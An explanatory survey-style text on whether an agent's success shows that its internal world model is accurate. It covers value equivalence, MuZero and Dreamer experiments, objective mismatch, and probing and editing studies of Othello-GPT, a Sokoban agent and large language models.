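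The researchers tested this in a simple simulated world called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm's end it should reach. In one version of the world, the controls for "up" and "down" work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent isn't told which version it is in, so it has to try a control to find out. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times. They then trained probes to read the version from the agent's inner activity at the fork, and a small network to predict the next state from that activity and the action taken.

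| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy after trying an arm | Prediction error at the fork | Error when always guessing the commonest next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Memory of the last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent memory of states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

The agents without memory did worse than the 50% they could have reached by always committing to an arm, because they often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The probes did no better than chance when the other agents first reached the fork, as expected, since nothing in the corridor had shown which version it was. After these agents had tried an arm and come back, the probes were almost always right.

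But more success didn't always mean a better model. The agents that remembered the last three steps succeeded most often, yet their inner activity predicted the next state less accurately than that of the agents with a recurrent memory of states. With only eight runs each, the differences in success could be due to chance, but the gap in prediction error is large. The mismatch fits the theory, which implies only that a successful agent's memory must distinguish the versions. Yamin and colleagues prove that we can also decode the local transition probabilities if the memory is good enough to predict the value of extra goals that test single steps. That condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because the value of such a goal depends only on how likely each next state is.

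Agents like these have a limited form of accuracy under change, since they can tell which of two sets of conditions they are in. They don't need to know whether crossed wires or a reversed motor swapped the controls.

### What even perfect success leaves open

If the robot sees every state and is optimal at every goal of any depth, we can recover its transition function as precisely as we like. But that function still doesn't determine what causes what among things that happen at the same time.

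Suppose there are a lamp and a buzzer beside the door. In the step after a pull, both come on 60% of the time, only the lamp 20%, only the buzzer 5%, and neither 15%. Perhaps the lamp triggers the buzzer. In that case the lamp comes on 80% of the time, and the buzzer sounds 75% of the time when the lamp is on and 25% of the time when it is off. Or perhaps the buzzer triggers the lamp. Then the buzzer sounds 65% of the time, and the lamp comes on 92% of the time when the buzzer sounds and 57% of the time when it doesn't. Both accounts give exactly the same four figures, because we can always split a joint probability in either order:

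P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

Richens and colleagues note that almost all transition functions are compatible with causation in either direction. The robot can plan perfectly for any goal involving the lamp and the buzzer without knowing which triggers which. But a technician could remove the bulb. The buzzer would then sound 25% of the time if the lamp triggers it, and still 65% of the time if it doesn't. So perfect success at every goal doesn't guarantee that the robot's model will be accurate when conditions change. If the robot could remove the bulb itself, the transition function would include the result, and the robot's choices could reveal it. For changes the robot can't make, we would need evidence that it copes with them, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models.

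The transition function also leaves open *counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, such as "the pull failed, but a kick would have opened the door." Nayebi proves this with two models in which, in effect, a hidden coin lands just before the robot acts. In one model, the door opens on heads, whether the robot pulls the lever or kicks the door. In the other, a pull opens the door on heads and a kick opens it on tails. Each action works half the time in both models, but the models differ on whether a kick would have worked in place of a successful pull.

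There is no such gap if the environment involves no chance, because the transition function then gives the one result of each action in each state, including actions the agent didn't take. Where chance plays a part, Nayebi concludes that closing the gap requires a model of the hidden source of chance and of how it affects each action, which is a matter of accuracy about hidden causes. The robot can be wrong about this without failing any more often, as long as the coin stays hidden. But if engineers give it a sensor that shows the coin before it acts, it can get through every time if the second model is true, by pulling on heads and kicking on tails, whereas it will still be stuck half the time if the first is true.

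## Agents that plan with a learned model

Researchers call an agent *model-based* if it has an explicit model of the world. Experiments on these agents are the most direct test of whether success shows that a model is accurate, because engineers can check the model's predictions directly and see whether agents with more accurate models succeed more often.

### Gather, fit, rehearse, act

A model-based agent usually learns by repeating four steps.

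1. It acts in the world and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. It adjusts its model until the model predicts this stored experience well.
3. It uses the model to find better actions without touching the real world.
4. It tries those actions in the real world, which produces new experience for the next round.

An agent can use a model to find better actions in two common ways. It can *plan* by trying out sequences of actions in the model before each move, then making the first move of the best sequence. Or it can *practise* in the model ahead of time, improving its policy by trial and error so that it can later act without looking ahead. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a model error during planning affects the next move, while an error during practice changes the policy.

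The loop corrects some errors much better than others. Suppose the robot in the corridor can leave by the lever, which works 70% of the time, or by a side passage that is clear 60% of the time. If its model's estimate for the lever is 90%, the robot will keep pulling it, and the new experience will bring the estimate down to about 70%. If the estimate is 10%, the robot will always take the passage and learn nothing more about the lever, so the error can last forever. To prevent this, designers usually make agents try some actions that look second-best.

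*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a well-known agent that practises inside its learned model. The model compresses each observation into a short code, then predicts the next code and the reward for a given action. Starting from moments in its stored experience, the agent uses the model to simulate 16 steps ahead. One network learns to choose actions in these simulated sequences, and another estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends. With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It also learned, without any human examples, to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires finding or making a series of 12 items.

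### What the model learns to predict

DreamerV3's model is trained to reconstruct the agent's observations as well as predict rewards, so an engineer can turn its codes back into pictures and see what it predicts.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), converts the current board or screen into an internal state, and its model predicts the next internal state for any proposed move. These states only have to yield correct predictions of the reward, the value of the position (how much reward will follow) and the move that MuZero's own search would choose, so they don't have to resemble real boards or screens. MuZero uses this model to search through many possible sequences of moves, and it plays Go, chess and shogi better than any human.

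The case for predicting less is that a model has limited capacity. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model that predicts images may devote its capacity to the background, which fills most of the picture, and neglect a small moving object that matters far more for control. Training a model to predict rewards and values does not favor this use of capacity.

But predicting more than the task requires can also help. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In some runs they stopped its codes from learning from rewards and values, and in others from reconstruction. Its performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3 also outscored MuZero on a standard set of 57 Atari games using a fraction of the computing power, though the two systems differ in many other ways. These results show that reconstruction is a good way to learn, but not that an agent needs a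 detailed picture of its world to act well.

### Right values from a wrong model

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model has to get right if an agent uses it only to compare values. Let v be a function that assigns a worth to every state. For a policy π, the *Bellman operator* T_π gives the value of taking one step from state s and then receiving the worth of the state the agent reaches:

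(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Here a is the action π chooses, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over everything that depends on chance. We can calculate the same quantity with a model's rewards and probabilities instead of the true ones, and call the result T̃_π. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

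T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

A value-equivalent model has to be right only about these averages, and very different probabilities can give the same average. An empirically adequate theory, similarly, has to be right only about what is observable.

Suppose a robot can either take a safe option or go through a door that is equally likely to lead to room A or room B. Its model wrongly predicts that the door always leads to room A. For simplicity, we ignore γ and give no reward for the step itself.

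| Worth of A | Worth of B | True value of the door | Value in the model | Safe option | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | door (right) |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 5 | door (wrong) |

When both rooms are worth 4, the model assigns the door its true value and the robot always chooses correctly. If the rooms are instead worth 8 and 0, the model assigns the door twice its true value, and the robot loses 1 on average each time it chooses the door over the safe option. The door works as it did before, but the robot's goals have changed, and its earlier successes gave no sign that this change would make it fail.

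The two sets of worths also differ in how much they reveal about a model. If a model gives room A a probability of p, the first set gives the door a value of 4p + 4(1 − p), which is 4 whatever p is. The second set gives it a value of 8p, which is correct only if p is one half. Grimm and colleagues prove that as we add policies and functions to the sets, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the true one is left. A new function rules out no more models if it is a combination of functions already in the set.

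The random world in Richens and colleagues' experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, so a full description of it needs 1,900 free probabilities. A single function v fixes at most one average for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Determining the whole model therefore takes at least 19 functions, though an agent with one goal may need only a few.

A model can even get the right value by predicting something that never happens. Suppose A is worth 8, B is worth 0, and a third room, C, is worth 4, but the door never leads to C. A model that always predicts C still gives the door its true value. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under fairly general conditions, a model that leaves out chance in this way can give the right values for one step in an environment that involves chance.

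They also show that training can favour such a model over the true one. Suppose training takes one prediction from a model and scores it by the squared difference between the predicted room's worth and the worth of the room the robot reaches. The model that always predicts room C is off by 4 every time, so its average squared error is 16. The true model predicts A half the time and B half the time. It matches the room reached on half of the trials and is off by 8 on the others, so its average squared error is 32. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, which is 16 for the true model, so the two models tie. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model always makes a single prediction.

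### Testing MuZero's model

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects MuZero's training with this theory, which raises the question of whether MuZero's model is value equivalent, and for which policies. To investigate this, He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023). These environments had no randomness, so the researchers could compare the total reward a model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward it actually earned.

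For the actions an agent would normally take, its model's predictions were almost perfect over a few steps. The errors grew over longer sequences, even within the ten steps (five in Breakout) for which MuZero had trained its model. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the agents' own policies.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole-balancing task and of four in the others. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the policies that the same agents adopted later, except in Breakout, where the five-step test may have been too short to show a difference. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, since its model may not predict a higher reward for a better policy.

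MuZero's search concentrates on moves to which its policy network, trained on earlier searches, gives high probability. To find out how much the model contributed, He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the search consider all moves equally. They also replaced MuZero's learned estimates of value with random play inside the model. The search could still balance the pole to some extent, though much less well than with the true rules. It failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout. When the researchers restored the guidance, planning improved on the policy network's choices in the first two tasks but not in Breakout.

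Besides saving time, the guidance therefore seems to keep the search among moves the agent has often tried, where the model is most accurate. A MuZero agent can thus succeed with a model that is wrong about most possible moves, as long as the agent rarely considers them. Its success is good evidence that the model is accurate about the agent's usual moves, but very weak evidence that it is accurate about the rest.

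Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) studied what MuZero's internal states represent. They trained agents on five games with an extra network that turned the internal states back into pictures. For Go and the board game Gomoku, the pictures stayed fairly accurate for several predicted moves, then blurred. For the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout blurred or vanished much sooner.

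In Gomoku, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. MuZero's search sometimes continued past the end of the game, to positions where White completed a row after Black had won. It also considered placing a stone on an occupied point, which the rules forbid. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurry, but the model still correctly valued the position after Black's win as a win for Black. Its values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

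The search can also cancel out some of the model's errors because it averages the values of many predicted positions. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than the individual values. A larger search improved play in both board games. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulated sequences per move, possibly because errors had built up.

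### When better prediction doesn't mean better control

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents with more accurate models earn more reward. They used 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. They measured accuracy by *likelihood*, the probability a model gave to what happened next. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when they measured accuracy on data from expert performances, but they found no clear relationship on data covering the full range of situations.

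They then took a model that the agent had used to earn a reward of 176 at balancing the pole, close to the maximum of about 180. They searched for small changes to the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the agent's reward without making the model's predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the predictions, measured by likelihood, improved slightly.

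A model with a higher likelihood can be worse for planning, because likelihood is an average over many predictions and success may depend on only a few of them. For example, a robot might have to cross a floor of 100 tiles, one of which is missing. A model that is right about every tile except the missing one is 99% accurate. A model that is wrong about ten harmless tiles but right about the missing one is only 90% accurate, yet it is better for crossing the floor. Lambert and colleagues call this problem *objective mismatch*, because the agent trains its model to predict accurately but uses it to get reward.

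One remedy is to give more weight in training to situations like those an expert would encounter. Lambert and colleagues found that this helped when there was little data, but the method requires knowing roughly what the best performance looks like. Wei, Lambert and colleagues survey many other remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and describe how best to learn a model as an unresolved question.

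A model that is accurate only where the current task needs it can fail on a new one. Lambert and colleagues trained models on balancing the pole with the cart at the centre of its track, then used them to balance it elsewhere. The agent did well near the centre but got worse as the goal moved to parts of the track the cart had seldom visited. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

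Researchers have found the same problem in newer models that predict video. *World-in-World* (2025) tested such models by letting agents use them to carry out tasks. Realistic images did not guarantee success, and correctly predicting the effects of the agent's actions mattered more. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a model can look accurate but get the physics wrong, or can help an agent without producing a recognisable image.

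### How small errors grow

A model that is nearly right about one step can be badly wrong about fifty, because it has to base each prediction on the one before. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 millimetre to an object's predicted position. If the errors simply add up, the prediction is off by 16 mm after 16 steps and 50 mm after 50. But many systems magnify small differences, as when a pole that leans slightly further falls faster. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total error in millimetres after n steps is

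1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ = (1.1ⁿ − 1)/0.1.

Suppose a learned model adds 1 mm of new error at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%. The total error is 36 mm after 16 steps and more than a metre after 50. If each step instead shrinks the existing error by 10%, the total never reaches 10 mm. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how far model errors can distort the reward an agent expects. The limit is tighter if the learned model, reward and policy magnify differences in their inputs less.

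The errors can also grow with each step. Once the model predicts a situation that could not really happen, its next prediction starts from a situation unlike any in its training.

An agent can avoid much of this by planning only a short way ahead and looking at the world again after every move. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that an agent of this kind earned almost exactly the reward its model predicted on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. But a long, successful performance by such an agent doesn't show that its model can predict far ahead, because it can complete a task of a thousand steps with a model that is accurate for only ten.

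### How planners exploit errors

Errors do more harm when an agent uses its model to search for the best plan. Suppose the agent compares 100 plans that each have a true value of 50. Its model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 75. The more plans it compares, the more it overestimates the one it chooses.

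*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where it had to survive monsters that threw fireballs. The agent got a high score in the model by making the fireballs go out, which is impossible in the real game. A player who only dodged the fireballs might never have noticed this flaw in the model.

Random errors in the reward do less harm if they differ each time. Timor and colleagues show that with REINFORCE, a standard method for improving a policy, reward errors that average zero make learning noisier but do not push the policy in a wrong direction, and more practice reduces the noise. But if the model always lets the agent put out fireballs, more practice will only make the agent better at putting them out.

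*WoVR* (2026) describes how a robot's policy can also learn to repeat a false success caused by errors early in a long imagined sequence. It starts some imagined sequences close to the difficult moments of a task, especially ones where the robot has recently failed, so that errors have less time to build up.

### Agents trained inside generated worlds

Agents can now learn much of their behaviour in video worlds generated by a model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) taught an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without letting it interact with the game during training. Its model first learned to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent then learned to imitate the human players and to predict when they had completed a task. Finally, it improved its policy by practising inside the model.

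The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a large vision-language model and only imitated humans made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practising inside the model also made Dreamer 4 better than a version that only imitated humans, and the gains were biggest on the hardest items.

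This improvement is better evidence that the model is accurate than the raw success rate is. Much of the agent's skill came from human players, who already knew how Minecraft works. But if the practice had mainly taught the agent to exploit flaws in the model, the agent would have got worse at the real game. The training did include a penalty for straying far from human play, which probably helped by keeping the agent where the model is accurate, as MuZero's policy network does.

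The researchers also had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best earlier model tested. In that earlier model, large structures tended to appear after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. Finding a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, far longer than the model's memory, but Dreamer 4 can find one because it sees the real game at every step.

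Another experiment tested whether the model stayed accurate when conditions changed. The researchers trained it on videos from all three regions of Minecraft, but included the players' actions only for the ordinary region. They then measured how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two regions, which look completely different. Depending on the measure, it achieved 76% or 80% of the improvement that a model gained from having the actions for all three regions. So what it had learned about the effects of actions largely carried over to the other two.

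Training in generated worlds can also help robots. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) evaluated policies trained inside seven learned models on two simulated tasks. All of them did better than a policy that had only imitated demonstrations, but worse than policies trained directly in the test simulator, which had the advantage of being tested in the same world they trained in. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the models made 25% and 30% progress through the task, compared with 10% for imitation alone. *World-Gymnast* (2026) found that training in a conventional simulator, SIMPLER, was less suitable for real-world use than training in a learned video model.

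Engineers also use learned models to predict how well a robot will do before they run it. *WALL-SS* (2026) ran the same policies 600 times in its model and 600 times on a real robot, from matching starting points. The success rates differed by about six percentage points on average. *ProWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between success in its model and real success across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models.

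When ProWorld's training data left out failed attempts, the success rate in the model, y, was related to the real success rate, x, by roughly y = 0.76x + 18.4, with both in per cent. A policy that always failed on the real robot would therefore appear to succeed about 18% of the time in the model. After the researchers added failures to the training data, this figure fell to about 11%. A model trained mostly on successes tends to predict success, even for policies that fail. Dreamer 4's designers guarded against the same problem by training its predictions of what happens next on ordinary play rather than on clips chosen because the player had completed a task.

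These tests used fixed policies. A policy that keeps learning inside a model is harder to predict because it reaches situations that earlier policies never did. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed model fails most often in those situations. One answer is to keep running the new policy and training the model on the results, which repeats the loop from its first step.

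A generated world can also be useful when much of its content is false. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained language-model agents to search for information in completely invented but consistent worlds, and their skills carried over to real searches. Using invented facts also stopped the agents from confusing what they found in the simulation with what they knew about the real world. An agent can learn to check one page against another even if every company and date on those pages is made up. Its later success shows that the simulation was right about how searching works, but doesn't show whether the simulated facts were true.

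## Signs of world models inside networks not built to have one

Engineers can check an explicit model's predictions directly, but in a model-free agent they have to look for a model in the agent's choices or inside its network. Recovering a model from choices alone depends on the agent doing well at many goals. Looking inside the network can reveal a good model even in an agent that plans badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

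### Reading a network's activity and altering it

When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers train a probe to predict a feature of the world from these numbers. For example, they might record the activity of a robot's network as the robot drives around, noting each time whether the door is open. They would then train a probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "open" if the total is high enough.

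An accurate probe is only weak evidence that the network has a model, because the probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose a robot stores only the distance it rolled on each of its last hundred moves. A probe that adds up these distances can give the robot's exact position, though the robot itself never calculates it. Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. Researchers therefore keep their probes small, and compare them with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

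Even if the information is in the network, the network may not use it. Ophelia could carry an accurate map in her pocket but find her way by signposts. To find out whether she uses the map, we could secretly swap the chapel and the graveyard on it. If she sets off for the chapel and arrives at the graveyard, she was using the map.

Researchers can do something similar to a network by editing its activity while it runs. If x is the activity and w is the probe's list of weights for "open", then

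x′ = x + αw

moves the activity towards what the probe reads as an open door, and the number α sets how far. If the robot then rolls into the shut door, that is much better evidence that it uses this activity to represent the door. The behaviour has to change in the way the altered world would call for, since random damage to a network also changes what it does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that a good edit should change the targeted information without corrupting the rest.

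### A board inside a network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the legal moves depend on discs that may have changed colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the list of squares played so far. They gave it no information about the board, the colours or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games made an illegal prediction 5% of the time. To test whether the network was memorising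 whole games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer of the network, for linear probes and for slightly more complex two-layer probes.

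| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe did badly on the untrained network, so the probe alone couldn't explain its success on the trained one. But it was unclear why a linear probe couldn't find the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, while the earlier linear probes had looked for whether it was black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

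Converting "mine" to "black" also requires information about whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is about to move, or if it is yours and White is about to move, and no single weighted sum can express a rule of that form. A probe that identified the 53% of squares that are empty and picked colours at random for the rest would be about 76% accurate. The linear probes for black and white in this later study were about 75% accurate.

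Li and colleagues had already shown that the network uses its internal board to predict moves. They adjusted the network's activity step by step until the probe's reading of one square changed to a different disc, then let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing. In 1,000 cases the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. If the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow others, it would have had no way to get these boards right.

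Nanda and colleagues did as well by simply adding their linear probe's weights to the network's activity. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. Edits like these also help answer Putnam's permutation argument, because changing the activity for one square affects the moves that depend on that square and not those that depend on another.

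In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one small network.

Othello-GPT is a rare case of accuracy about hidden causes. It never observes the discs, just as the robots in the corridor never observe the latch, yet it represents the discs correctly and uses those representations. Its problem was easier than the robots' because the rules and the moves together determine where every disc is, whereas no number of pulls can show whether a latch or an attendant is behind the door. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also cautions that a network that can track an Othello board may not be able to track the wider world, which is open-ended and noisy.

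### One model or many local rules?

According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), Othello-GPT seems to work out the board from many separate rules, each covering a few squares and often only roughly correct. A program written by a person would probably keep a board in memory and apply the same rule after every move. One of Othello-GPT's rules is, in effect, that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. When this is wrong, later layers usually correct it.

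The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal line ending at a particular square. Lin and colleagues found individual neurons that detect about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. They also found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early on.

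Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* and found that simple rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Excluding squares near the centre, a move's probability fell almost to zero in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. So the neurons do what their rules suggest, but in most positions something else in the network kept the move's probability up.

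Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post replied that local rules may just be what an algorithm looks like when it runs in parallel. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work out the board move by move, which can take up to 60 steps. If an ordinary program for checking legal moves ran all its checks at once, it might also look like a mass of small, unrelated checks.

This seems a good reply to the claim that the network has no model. The local rules describe how the network builds and uses its board, and the edits show that its moves depend on that board. But this account is incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the full board. It may use a shortcut then, because an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. Editing the board still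 worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network appears to combine the shortcut with the board.

The local rules matter more for whether the model stays accurate when conditions change. A large collection of rules about particular squares can have gaps that show up only in rare positions, whereas a general rule for trapping discs would work on any board. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps might explain the few illegal moves Othello-GPT still makes.

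### Representing a state and predicting what an action will do

A photograph of a chessboard represents its state, but it doesn't predict what happens if someone moves the bishop. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a representation, which captures relevant features of the world, from a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next, and from a causal model, which specifies the mechanisms that let someone work out the effects of intervening. Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model requires predictions, so Othello-GPT's board representation is not a world model on its own.

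Othello-GPT must capture some of the game's dynamics to keep its board up to date. Nanda and colleagues could detect which discs each move had just flipped, and editing this information changed the network's next predictions accordingly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the game's rules in the network's activity. Their linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell whether an illegal move placed a disc on an occupied square, failed to trap any discs or was played out of turn. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they haven't yet tested whether altering this activity makes the network break the rules.

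These tests don't measure whether the network can predict the result of a move before it is made. Othello-GPT doesn't need to make such predictions, because its training rewarded it for legal moves and not for winning. This ability is more likely to be found in a network that has to choose actions for their later effects.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no explicit model that learned the game by trial and error, with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. Its network does three rounds of computation before each move.

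Since the agent had no explicit model, the researchers needed a definition of planning that didn't require one. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. The probes did far better than probes given the raw picture of the board, and their predictions tended to form routes from boxes to targets.

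The researchers could also watch the plans develop. The agent extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In one example, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then gave one a different target. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

To test whether the agent used its plans, researchers designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited its activity to mark the short route as "never" and to mark the first step of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size using random weights.

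| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edits | Box goes the long way | Same, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random edits sometimes worked too, perhaps because disrupting the short route was enough. The probe's edits worked much more often. They marked only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself.

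These results show that the agent has plans, but a plan could come from memorised routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network stores them in grids of numbers, with one number for each square of the board. In a "right" grid, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. The network's learned weights then raise the number on the next square to the right, which is where the push would take the box. These weights therefore contain part of a transition function. Walls produce negative numbers that stop a route. These negative numbers can spread back along the route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.

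When the researchers cleared the memory of the 59 grids that hold routes, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Clearing the other 37 grids reduced it by 11%, whereas clearing 37 randomly chosen route grids reduced it by 41%. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the weights that extend routes. Its rules carry over to new squares because engineers designed the network to apply the same weights at every square, an advantage Othello-GPT doesn't have.

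The Sokoban agent sees the whole board and chance plays no part in the game, so these studies can't test accuracy about hidden causes. They show accuracy about outcomes, since the agent correctly represents where a push will take a box. There is also some evidence of accuracy under change. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the agent replanned after a new wall blocked its route, and formed sensible plans for five or six boxes. It even planned in levels where the agent itself was missing from the board, though in some levels the plan later disappeared. Because these are selected examples rather than success rates, they show that the agent can adapt but not how reliably it does so.

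Leela, a stronger player, also seems to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that this chess program's network represents its own best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Larger language models

Recent work on large language models shows that reading a network's internal states and altering them can support very different conclusions. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. In the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme. This suggests, but does not establish, that the models choose their rhyme before starting the second line.

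The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, though replacing the activity at the word "fright" itself worked well. So these two models carried information about the rhyme at the line break but used the earlier word to produce the rhyme. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three models planned the rhyme in the same way.

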